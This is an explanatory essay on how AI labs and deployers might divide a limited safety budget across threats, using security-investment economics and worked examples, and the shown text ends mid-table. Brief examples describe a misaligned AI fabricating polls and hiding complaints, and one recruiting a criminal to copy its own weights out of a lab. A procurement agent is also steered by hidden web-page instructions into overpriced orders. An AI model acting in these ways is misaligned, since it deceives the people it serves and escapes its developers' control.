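# How to divide a limited AI safety budget among different risks

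## The problem of dividing safety effort

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) spend money, staff time and computing power on lowering the chance that their systems do harm. They don't have enough of any of these to deal fully with every danger, so they have to divide them. For example, a frontier lab, meaning a company that develops the most capable AI models, might have one research team free for the next year. The team could harden the servers that hold the lab's newest model against theft by a foreign intelligence service. It could improve the safeguards that stop customers from getting help with biological weapons. Or it could study whether the model has picked up goals that its developers never intended. All three projects are worth doing, but choosing one delays the other two.

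### What the lab has to spend

Safety effort is the money, staff time or computing power used to reduce the chance or size of harm from AI. It can be hard to separate from other work. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab could record the cost as either safety or commercial spending. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a scheme for auditing how AI companies use their computers, has a separate supplement for distinguishing capabilities research from other research. Safety effort also takes resources from other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that splits its computing power ("compute") among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two.

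A safety budget is hard to divide as a single sum of dollars because staff and compute do different jobs. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computers run the tests. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that "compute without researchers has nothing worth running". Researchers also need compute to find out which of their ideas work.

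How far compute and researchers can substitute for each other is unsettled. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. An elasticity of zero means that firms need the two in fixed proportions. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes. It was −0.10, not statistically different from zero, when they counted only experiments near the scale of the largest models. These figures describe AI research in general, and how easily one input replaces the other may well vary between safety tasks.

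For some safety work, nearly all the expense is compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new monitoring system at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about a fifth. The company also stopped some training for two weeks while it hardened its research systems, according to the same report. Hiring more researchers would not have provided the extra compute or made up for the lost training time.

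In other areas, compute has begun to replace staff. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and flattery of the user. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because people could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. It also covered only faults that a benchmark can score, and left out problems where a person has to judge the work. How much staff time a lab can replace with compute therefore depends on the threat, and a plan that looks balanced in dollars may still leave some work without enough people.

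### Four kinds of threat

A threat is a source of harm that a company can put effort into reducing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sort threats into four kinds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. For example, an AI system helping to plan a new city might fabricate polls in favour of its own layout and hide the complaints. A mistake involves no bad intent. An AI agent running a power grid might cause a blackout by overloading a line that it does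 not know needs maintenance. Structural risks come from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault. For example, governments and firms might hand over one decision after another to AI until people have lost control of much of politics and the economy.

The risks are grouped by the remedies they need. Against misuse, a lab secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious users and restricts access. Against misalignment, it tries to supervise training better and guards against the finished model as it would against an insider who might be disloyal. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, deals with most mistakes. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single lab cannot supply. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse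 and misalignment, where they think severe harm is most likely.

Shah and colleagues point out that these kinds of risk overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the lab. The kinds also don't match budget lines exactly. Two of the free team's three options, theft and weapons, fall under misuse, but they compete with each other as much as with the study of misalignment.

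A deployer, an organisation that uses or sells a product built on an AI model, has different choices. A bank that rents a model usually has no say in how the lab trained it or guards its weights, but it can decide which model to use, what the model may access and when a person must approve an action. It might spend spare money either on testing an agent on more cases before launch or on paying a clerk to check the larger payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including "least privilege" (an agent gets only the access its task requires) and human oversight. It finds that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure safety alone.

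One party's effort can also change another's. In the model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a general developer moves first and a specialist then adapts the product. A weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than no requirement, because the developer cuts its own effort and relies on the specialist to reach the minimum. A deployer may therefore be wrong to treat the lab's effort as fixed.

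### Expected loss and what effort buys

To compare such different jobs, security economists start from expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The response curve, which they call a breach probability function, shows how that probability falls as effort rises. If p(x) is the probability after effort x and L is the size of the harm, the expected loss with no effort is p(0) × L. The residual risk is the expected loss that remains after effort x, p(x) × L. The marginal return is the reduction in expected loss from one more unit of effort, [p(x) − p(x + 1)] × L.

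This example uses invented numbers for two of the lab's options. Theft of the model would cost $100 million and has a 10% chance of happening this year, and each team working on security halves that chance. Serious weapons misuse would cost $2 billion and has a 1% chance, and each team working to prevent it cuts that chance by a tenth.

| Teams at work | Theft: probability | Theft: residual risk | Return on the latest team | Weapons: probability | Weapons: residual risk | Return on the latest team |
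|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $10m | – | 1% | $20m | – |
| 1 | 5% | $5m | $5m | 0.9% | $18m | $2m |
| 2 | 2.5% | $2.5m | $2.5m | 0.81% | $16.2m | $1.8m |
| 3 | 1.25% | $1.25m | $1.25m | 0.729% | $14.6m | $1.6m |

The expected loss from weapons misuse is twice that from theft. But the first team would save $5 million working on theft and only $2 million working on weapons misuse, because the probability of theft is easier to reduce. Once two teams are working on theft, a third would save $1.25 million there, so it would save more as the first team on weapons misuse.

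The table assumes that somebody knows the probabilities and the shape of the curves. It also assumes that the two jobs are separate, so that work on one doesn't affect the other and the benefits add up. This second assumption often fails when an intelligent opponent is looking for a way in.

### Minimum, sum and maximum

Economists met the same difficulty in studying public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everyone regardless of who pays for them. They usually added up what each person contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considered two other rules alongside the sum. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2003) then applied all three to the reliability and security of computer systems, using city walls as an illustration.

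Let x₁, x₂, … , xₙ be the efforts that go into the separate parts of a defence, and F the protection that results.

- **Sum-of-efforts rule:** F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. The strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders.
- **Weakest-link rule:** F = min(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ). The wall varies in height, and the enemy climbs over at the lowest point.
- **Best-shot rule:** F = max(x₁, x₂, … , xₙ). The city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

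Suppose three parts of a system have received 2, 3 and 7 units of effort. Protection is 12 under the sum rule, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 7 under the best-shot rule. Under the sum rule, one more unit adds the same protection wherever it goes. Under the weakest-link rule it helps only if it goes to the part with 2, and under the best-shot rule only if it goes to the part with 7. In Varian's model, the chance that the system works, P(F), rises with protection F at a diminishing rate. A lab therefore needs to work out separately how efforts combine and how P responds to F. Varian adds that many real systems mix the three rules.

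### Three places where efforts combine

The argument that "safety is only as strong as its weakest link" may be about rival companies, several routes into one company, or the barriers along one of those routes. The right rule for dividing effort can differ among these three cases, so each needs its own analysis.

When there are several developers, the weakest-link rule is roughly right for misuse. Shah and colleagues note that if one lab installs safeguards and its competitors do not, an adversary can switch to the less secure system. The best-shot rule may be closer for published research, since every lab can use one lab's good method for detecting misalignment. Separate developers also choose their efforts separately, which is the case Varian analyses. Under the sum rule, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost ends up doing all the work while the rest free ride. Under the weakest-link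 rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone. Neither result applies directly to a single lab, where one management can tell every team what to do.

There are different routes to the same harm within one lab. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can try to trick the version that customers use, or steal the weights and remove the safeguards by further training. Shah and colleagues give the second route as a reason for protecting the weights. An attacker who is free to choose takes the easier route, so here too the weakest defence determines the overall protection. Accidents are different because nobody directs them at the weakest defence, so the expected losses from different kinds of accident add up.

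A single route also has successive steps. An attacker on the customer route has to get an account, get past the model's training to refuse, and escape the monitoring system. If the total time and money required is what deters attackers, the obstacles add up and the sum rule fits. If one obstacle stops everyone regardless of the others, the best-shot rule fits. Three barriers that each let through one attempt in ten will together let through one in a thousand if they fail independently. This calculation doesn't hold if there is a shared failure, where a single trick defeats all three.

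Attackers can choose the easiest route to misusing a lab's model, or use a rival's model if that is easier. Suppose the customer route has barriers that take an attacker 4, 3 and 5 units of effort to pass, 12 in all, and the theft route has barriers that take 2 and 3, or 5 in all. The lab's protection against misuse is the lower total, 5. If a rival offers an equally useful model that takes only 4 units to misuse, attackers will use that instead. Adding 2 units to the customer route would then achieve nothing, and adding 2 to the theft route would raise the lab's protection to 7 but attackers would still use the rival's model. In practice the rival's model is often a little worse, so the lab's safety work has some value while the gap lasts. Casper and colleagues estimate that models with freely downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

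### Where the free team might go

There are five main views about how to divide a safety team's effort. The first is to follow marginal returns, putting effort wherever a year's work would reduce expected loss the most, even if a larger danger has to wait. The second is to strengthen the weakest point first, on the expectation that attackers will find it. The third is that, if attackers must overcome the sum of the defences, the lab can add protection at whichever step takes the least effort, without bringing every step up to the same level. The fourth is to guard against irrecoverable harms before trying to reduce average losses. The fifth is to spread effort across different methods, because nobody knows in advance which safeguard will fail and similar safeguards tend to fail together.

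The disagreement is partly about how fast returns fall. If a second team working on a threat achieves almost as much as the first, there is little reason to spread teams across threats. The disagreement is also about the size of the budget, which all five views can treat as fixed even though a lab's managers set it. By its own estimate, the AI developer Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work in one week of July 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Another question is whether anyone can estimate the probabilities well enough to rank threats at all.

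Work to reduce one risk may also increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that reliably does what its controller wants will do the same for someone who steals it, so alignment work can make security more urgent.

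## The view that effort should follow marginal returns

In the example of theft and weapons misuse, the first team did the most good by working on theft, the smaller risk, because it was easier to reduce. The marginal-returns view applies that reasoning to the whole budget. The mathematics comes from computer security, where Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. People mostly quote their answer, a ceiling of about 37% of the expected loss, but their method can also be used to split a fixed budget, which is more useful for AI safety.

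### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model has three main quantities. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no new protection. The potential loss L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. The firm can't influence how often it comes under attack, so L is constant, and vL is the expected loss with no new spending. The amount the firm spends on new protection is z, in the same currency as L.

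The response curve S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

- S(z, 0) = 0. An asset that nobody can breach stays that way.
- S(0, v) = v. Spending nothing changes nothing.
- For any v between 0 and 1, S falls as z rises, but more and more slowly, and it gets as close to zero as the firm likes if the firm spends enough.

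The third assumption matters most. It means that the first dollar is always the most effective, and that no finite sum makes a vulnerable asset perfectly safe. It also rules out start-up costs. Gordon and Loeb justify leaving these out by treating z as an addition to the security that the firm already has, such as a firewall and some staff time.

The net benefit of spending z is [v − S(z, v)]L − z. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

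−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

Here S_z is the slope of the curve with respect to spending, and z* is the best amount to spend. The left side is the marginal return. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

To get definite answers, Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

- **Class I:** S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
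- **Class II:** S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

For a class I curve with β = 1 and α = 0.00001, a firm facing a 50% chance (v) of a breach that would cost it $400,000 (L) has an expected loss of $200,000. The firm does best by spending about $41,400, or 20.7% of the expected loss, which lowers the chance of a breach to about 35%. It accepts the remaining risk because reducing it further would cost more than it saves.

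For both classes, z* is less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, so the firm should never spend more than 36.8% of the expected loss, and often it should spend much less. On class I curves, the largest possible share is [β/(β + 1)]^(β + 1), which is 25% when β = 1 and rises towards 36.8% as β grows.

### Why the most vulnerable asset may get less

On class I curves, a firm should spend the most on whatever is easiest to attack, because the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability (v) once that amount is above zero. On class II curves, the best amount rises with v and then falls back to zero. With α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, a firm facing a class II curve should protect an asset only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7.

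On that curve, spending $40,000 on an asset with v = 0.4 lowers the chance of a breach from 40% to about 28% and saves about $49,000. Spending the same sum on an asset with v = 0.9 lowers the chance only from 90% to 86% and saves about $15,000. The firm should not spend money protecting the second asset, even though its expected loss is more than twice as large. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell a division. So many people inside and outside the company know about the sale that watching a few of them hardly reduces the chance of a leak. An AI lab that has already published a model's weights is in a similar position, since better security on its own servers won't stop anyone from copying that model.

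A very vulnerable asset can also get less money for the opposite reason, because spending on it is unusually effective. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, later turned the model into a procedure for managers. A firm values each set of information, estimates its vulnerability, multiplies the two, and then adds $1 million at a time wherever that saves more than $1 million. In their example, a database worth $100 million with a vulnerability of 60% gets $4 million. One of the same value with a vulnerability of 80% gets only $3 million, because they assume that spending reduces the higher vulnerability faster, so further spending stops being worthwhile sooner.

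In that example, the database that started out more vulnerable oddly ends up safer after the first $1 million is spent on each. Its chance of a breach falls from 80% to 10%, while the other's falls from 60% to 15%. Willemson argues in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the original model lacks a condition on how the remaining vulnerability depends on the starting vulnerability. If equal spending should never make the weaker asset the safer one, at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

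In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) showed that the best amount to spend never falls as vulnerability rises if an extra dollar always takes at least as many percentage points off the risk of the more vulnerable asset. This condition holds for class I curves but not for class II curves when v is close to 1. In *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, a study of a security rating scheme planned by Japan's economy ministry, Kanai and Matsuura (2026) describe an earlier extension by Matsuura in which spending also discourages attacks. If this effect is strong enough, heavy spending on highly vulnerable assets is worthwhile even on class II curves.

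### Several threats and one budget

Gordon and Loeb's original model has a single threat and lets the firm choose its total spending. Suppose instead that a lab faces n threats and has a fixed budget B. Let Eᵢ be the expected loss from threat i with no effort, and let fᵢ(zᵢ) be the fraction of that loss that remains after effort zᵢ. The lab wants to make the total

E₁f₁(z₁) + E₂f₂(z₂) + … + Eₙfₙ(zₙ)

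as small as possible, while z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ = B and no zᵢ is negative.

The marginal return on threat i is −Eᵢfᵢ′(zᵢ), where fᵢ′ is the slope of fᵢ. Suppose the last unit of effort on one threat saves $3 million and the last unit on another saves $2 million. Moving a unit from the second threat to the first would save about $1 million more without any increase in the budget, so the lab has not yet found the best split. It can go on making such moves until there is nothing left to gain. At that point some number r satisfies two conditions:

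- −Eᵢfᵢ′(zᵢ) = r for every threat that gets some effort
- −Eᵢfᵢ′(0) ≤ r for every threat that gets none

All funded threats have the same marginal return, r, and the lab ignores any threat on which even the first unit of effort would return less than r. One more unit of budget would also save r. A firm that can choose its own budget spends until the last dollar saves one dollar, so Gordon and Loeb's stopping rule is the special case r = 1.

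The best argument for the marginal-returns view is that if returns fall as effort rises on each threat, any split that meets the two conditions minimizes expected loss. Anyone who prefers another split of the same budget has to accept a higher expected loss or dispute the estimates.

### An example with three threats

Suppose three threats, A, B and C, have expected losses of 100, 60 and 200. Spending z units of effort on a threat reduces its expected loss from E to E × exp(−kz), where k is 0.10 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.005 for C. One unit of effort therefore removes roughly 10%, 5% and 0.5% of the remaining loss, respectively. The budget is 30 units of effort.

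On curves of this shape, the marginal return is k times the remaining loss. It starts at 10 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. So the lab begins with A alone, and after about 12 units the return on A has fallen to 3. From there it divides its effort between A and B, keeping their returns equal as both fall. To find where the budget runs out, solve −Eᵢfᵢ′(zᵢ) = r for each funded threat, which gives zᵢ = ln(kᵢEᵢ/r)/kᵢ, and make the two amounts add up to 30:

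10 ln(10/r) + 20 ln(3/r) = 30

The solution is r ≈ 1.65. That is still higher than the return of 1 that the lab would get from starting on C.

| Threat | Expected loss with no effort | k | Marginal return at the start | Best effort | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 18.0 | 16.5 |
| B | 60 | 0.05 | 3 | 12.0 | 33.0 |
| C | 200 | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 360 | – | – | 30 | 249.5 |

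The largest risk, C, gets nothing because effort barely reduces it. Every other way of dividing the 30 units leaves a larger total loss. Splitting them equally leaves 263.4, and dividing them in proportion to expected loss leaves 274.2. Putting everything into C, on the principle that the biggest danger should come first, leaves 332.1.

The result depends on the size of the budget. C begins to receive effort once the budget passes 45 units, when the returns on A and B have fallen to 1. It then gets 87% of each additional unit because its return falls so slowly. With a budget of 100, C would get about 48 units, A about 25 and B about 27. A small lab could therefore give C nothing while a large one gives it the largest share, even if they agree on every number in the table.

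An error in k matters even more. Suppose the true k for C is 0.02 instead of 0.005. With a budget of 30, the best split is then about 12.5 units for A, 0.9 for B and 16.6 for C, so a lab that trusted the lower figure would have misallocated more than half its effort. Most risk assessments rate the likelihood and severity of a harm, but the best split here depends just as much on k, which a lab can find only by measuring a response curve.

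### Shared losses and lumpy projects

Adding up the losses in the table assumes that each threat does separate damage. Gordon and Loeb give an example of what changes when the damage overlaps. Two independent threats have an 80% and a 90% chance of occurring, and each succeeds one time in ten if it occurs. Adding the two gives a 17% chance of a breach. But if a second breach does no further damage, the firm should count only the chance of at least one, which is 16.28%. The gap is small here but grows with the probabilities. Overlap also makes protection against one threat worth less when the other is likely to destroy the same asset anyway.

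Later researchers have modelled some of these complications. *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks* (Huang and Behara, 2013) divides a fixed budget among different kinds of simultaneous attack. According to Kanai and Matsuura's review, *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to several targets and limited budgets, and lets spending reduce the size of the loss as well as its probability.

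A harder problem arises when work is worthless until enough of it is done, as may be true of a third of a monitoring system. The equal-returns rule can then lead to a bad allocation. Suppose that work on threat C achieves nothing below 25 units, but 30 units would cut its loss from 200 to 50. The marginal return on C is zero at the start, so a lab that moves one unit at a time will never begin work on it. Yet spending the whole budget on C would save 150, compared with 110.5 for the best split in the table. For projects like this, the lab has to compare complete packages of work instead of single units.

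Kanai and Matsuura study a Japanese scheme that awards companies three, four or five stars and gives no credit for spending that isn't enough to reach the next star. In their simulations, generous subsidies for reaching three stars can weaken a company's incentive to go on to four. A lab that rewards teams for completing a basic safety checklist might likewise weaken their incentive to do more.

### When a deployer can also use less AI

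A company that deploys AI can also lower its risk by using less AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses its AI use and its defence spending together. This firm partly creates its own vulnerability, whereas the firm in Gordon and Loeb's model takes its vulnerability as given.

Let A be how widely the firm uses AI and d its spending on defence. The capability of the AI is θ, the severity of a breach is λ, and m measures how well the firm has organised itself to benefit from AI. The firm's profit is

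(θ + m)A − A²/2 − [A/(A + d)] × λAθ − d

The first two terms are the value of using AI, less the growing cost of fitting it into the firm's work. The chance that an attacker gets in through the AI systems is A/(A + d), which rises with use and falls with defence. The damage from a break-in is λAθ. It rises with capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable systems wider access and more authority before they have the controls to match.

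At d = 0, the first unit of defence lowers the expected loss by λθ. It costs 1, so the firm should buy none unless λθ is greater than 1:

- d = 0 if λθ ≤ 1
- d = A(√(λθ) − 1) if λθ > 1

In the zero-spending region, the formula puts the chance of a break-in at 100%. Choi interprets this as leaving the extra exposure from AI undefended while the firm's ordinary security stays in place, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that a breach of the whole firm is certain. Zero spending can also be best against an attacker who reacts to the defence. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) describes a model in which the defender may do best to pay for finding flaws, repairing them, both or neither.

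Choi's formulas give these results when λ = 2 and m = 2:

| Capability θ | AI use if there were no risk | Best AI use | Best defence spending | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| 8 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 25% |

When capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the firm should use the AI less, although each use is worth more. Choi calls this a deployment paradox. It occurs whenever λ is above 1 and θ is below λ, because in that range a better system adds more to the cost of security than to output. The firm could avoid this by lowering λ, for example by limiting what data each AI system can reach, but Choi treats λ as something that changes only slowly. The paradox also depends on more capable systems getting more authority, so a firm that gives a better model no more access than the old one had can use it more.

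The model includes no data on how large these effects are in a real company, but it shows that a deployer who compares only different kinds of defence may miss the best option. If λθ is below 1, the next dollar of defence isn't worth spending, but using AI less or restricting its access may still be worthwhile.

### Which curves obey the 37% ceiling

The equal-returns rule doesn't depend on the 37% figure, which is about the size of the budget. Gordon and Loeb proved that ceiling only for particular families of curves and left open whether it holds for every curve that meets their three assumptions.

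It does not. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed counterexamples from the curve

S = v(1 − z/c)ⁿ for z below c, and S = 0 from there on

where c is the cost of removing the threat completely. The largest share of the expected loss that a firm should ever spend on such a curve is [(n − 1)/n]^(n − 1). With n just above 2, this is nearly 50%. For example, if the expected loss is 100 and c is also 100, the firm should spend about 50 and accept a remaining loss of about 25. Gordon and Loeb's assumptions don't allow the risk to reach exactly zero, so Willemson described how to replace the end of the curve with a long tail that never quite gets there. The best amount to spend stays the same.

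With n between 1 and 2, the share can be even higher, reaching about 79% when n = 1.1 and approaching 100% as n approaches 1. These curves break one technical condition, that the second derivative must be continuous. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) therefore gives the share as nearly 50% under the original conditions and nearly 100% only under the relaxed ones. Willemson saw no economic reason for the stricter condition, and it is hard to think of one, since no manager knows whether the second derivative of a response curve is continuous.

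Ordinary work can easily produce a curve close to these. Suppose a deployer has ten automated processes that each account for a tenth of its expected losses from accidents and cost the same to fix. The first repair removes 10% of the remaining risk, the fifth about 17%, and the last all of it. If the expected loss is 100 and fixing all ten processes costs 90, the deployer should fix them all, spending 90% of the expected loss.

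Lelarge found the condition that matters. The ceiling holds whenever the curve is log-convex, which means that each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. His proof is short. Let x be the best amount to spend and R the expected loss that remains afterwards. At that point one more dollar saves one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Each earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss must have been at least R × exp(x/R). Rearranging this gives

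x ≤ vL × (x/R) × exp(−x/R)

The expression y × exp(−y) is never greater than 1/e, so x can't exceed vL/e. Spending reaches this ceiling only when x = R. The firm then spends 37% of the original expected loss, and another 37% remains as residual risk.

In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou credit both Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge with extending the rule to a wide range of curves. Lelarge also explains why a log-convex curve might be common. Suppose each available protection blocks a fixed share of attacks, independently of the others, and the firm buys the best value first. Each purchase then blocks a smaller percentage of the remaining attacks per dollar than the last. This reasoning fails when protections work only in combination. If a lab has five equally exposed copies of a model's weights, securing four may do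 little to stop a determined thief until the fifth is secured too.

### The 37% figure and AI agents

According to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), Gordon, Loeb and Zhou recommend that organisations facing AI-driven cyberattacks generally keep their security budgets within the model's ceiling of 37% of expected losses, and update the estimates as threats change. This is close to the model's original use, since the organisation is still protecting its own information and AI mainly changes the attacker.

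Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, extend the ceiling to harm caused by a firm's own AI agents. In one example, an agent buys supplies for a factory. A seller's web page contains hidden instructions to treat a rival as unavailable, and the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone checks. The authors recommend spending no more than a third of the expected harm on human review, automatic cut-offs and records of what agents do, and they consider anything above that over-insuring.

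But the same book contains a model of human review in which the best level of spending exceeds this limit. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action and h the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action. If a share a of actions goes unreviewed, the expected harm per action is h × a(1 + 1.5a), because unreviewed errors spread to later actions. For the book's medium-risk agent, h is 0.8c, so the expected harm with no review is 2c per action. The combined cost of review and harm is lowest, at about 0.99c per action, when the firm reviews about 92% of actions. That review costs 0.92c, or 46% of the expected harm with no review. If the firm kept to the limit and spent only a third of that harm on review, the combined cost would rise to about 1.07c.

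Darapaneni and colleagues say their numbers are illustrative and that nobody has estimated them for a real agent. But the conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Reviewing the last few actions removes all the remaining harm, so the percentage removed per dollar rises and Lelarge's condition fails. Review of individual actions may often work like this. A deployer would do better to consider what the next hour of review is likely to catch than to cap spending at a third of the expected harm.

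### When the loss is a catastrophe

Even for curves where it holds, the ceiling gives little guidance on very large harms. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion and the ceiling is about $37 billion. A lab with a safety budget of $1 billion is so far below this that the ceiling can't help it decide whether to spend another $1 billion or another $20 billion. The ceiling also sets no minimum. If work on the threat achieves almost nothing, the best amount to spend can be zero, however large the loss.

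Gordon and Loeb did not design the model for such cases. They assume that the loss is finite and below some very large number, and they exclude cases where a loss could be catastrophic, such as the protection of national or public assets. They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes. Such a firm would consider a certain loss of $1 million as bad as a 1% chance of losing $100 million. They consider this assumption reasonable for ordinary breaches but unrealistic for catastrophes, and note that a firm that dislikes risk would spend more.

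The ceiling also depends on whose losses count. In the original model L is the firm's own loss, but most of the harm from a weapons attack would fall on other people. If a lab would bear $100 million of a $2 billion harm, a ceiling based on its own losses comes to less than 2% of the full expected loss. Gordon and his colleagues later extended the model to include the costs to others, which would make the ceiling twenty times higher in this case.

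The equal-returns rule still gives an answer when losses are huge, but the answer can go from one extreme to the other depending on the estimated loss. If the expected loss from threat C in the example rises from 200 to 20,000 while its k stays at 0.005, the return on the first unit of effort rises from 1 to 100. C then takes the entire budget of 30, although effort reduces the risk no more easily than before. Two labs that estimate the loss at 200 and 20,000 will therefore make completely different plans, and neither can check its estimate against past losses if the disaster has never happened.

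## The view that effort should go to the weakest point

In the three-threat example, the marginal-returns rule assigned nothing to threat C, the largest, because effort barely reduced it. That makes sense if C is a kind of accident, but A, B and C might be three ways for the same person to attack the lab. That person can notice that the lab has done nothing about C and use it, in which case the 30 units spent on A and B prevent nothing. On the weakest-point view, a defender facing an intelligent opponent should therefore put effort where the opponent would otherwise do best, even if the returns there are poor.

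### The lowest dyke

Hirshleifer (1983) imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. Once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Someone who builds three metres high next to a neighbour's two-metre dyke gets two metres of protection and wastes the third. Hirshleifer wanted to know how much people would contribute voluntarily. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that people free ride least under this weakest-link rule.

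A single lab can order every team to reach the same level of protection, but it still has to pay for all the work. If a system has ten parts and a unit of effort costs the same on each, one more unit of protection takes one unit of effort under the sum rule and ten under the weakest-link rule, one on each part. Varian shows that the best level of reliability is therefore always lower under the weakest-link rule, even when everyone cooperates perfectly.

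Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that the island story overlooks the possibility of an islander building a dyke around their own plot. If two people split a square island down the middle, each can enclose their own half with a dyke as long as three sides of the island, instead of two, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. A lab can similarly put a separate barrier around the servers that hold its model weights, so that a break-in through the email system no longer reaches them. Before strengthening the weakest point, it is worth asking whether everything valuable has to sit behind it.

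A flood over the lowest dyke ruins everybody, while a thief who picks the easiest target may leave the others alone. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* treats these as separate games, "weakest link" and "weakest target". Extra protection on the strong parts is useless in both, but a lab choosing among threats that do different amounts of damage is usually playing the "weakest target" game.

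### Defending first against an attacker who chooses

Suppose the lab divides its budget, and the attacker then sees how it was divided and makes one attack. As before, Eᵢfᵢ(zᵢ) is the loss that remains from threat i after effort zᵢ. In the previous section, Eᵢ included the chance that the threat would arise. Here the attacker decides whether it arises, so Eᵢ covers only the chance that the attack works and the damage it does.

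If the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, the lab's expected loss is the largest of

E₁f₁(z₁), E₂f₂(z₂), … , Eₙfₙ(zₙ)

and the lab wants to make that largest number as small as it can. Effort on anything but the worst threat is useless, because the attacker wasn't going to use the others anyway. So the lab works on the worst threat until its remaining loss has come down to that of the second worst. After that, lowering the first alone achieves nothing, since the attacker would simply switch, and the lab has to bring both down together until they meet the third. When the budget runs out, some number m satisfies two conditions:

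- Eᵢfᵢ(zᵢ) = m for every threat that gets some effort
- Eᵢ ≤ m for every threat that gets none

The weakest-point rule equalises the remaining loss across the threats the lab has worked on, so that an attacker has no reason to prefer one of them over another. The marginal-returns rule has the same form but equalises the return on the next unit of effort.

Some protection can't be divided into small amounts. A lab with two inspectors can't split them evenly among five systems, but it can choose at random which systems they inspect. *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) derives formulas for this case, in which the defender commits to the odds of protecting each asset and the attacker then responds to them.

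### The three threats again

Threat C starts at 200, compared with 100 for A and 60 for B. Spending all 30 units on C lowers it to 200 × exp(−0.005 × 30), or about 172. That is still well above A, so A and B get nothing.

| How the lab splits 30 units | Effort on A, B, C | Sum of remaining losses | Largest remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
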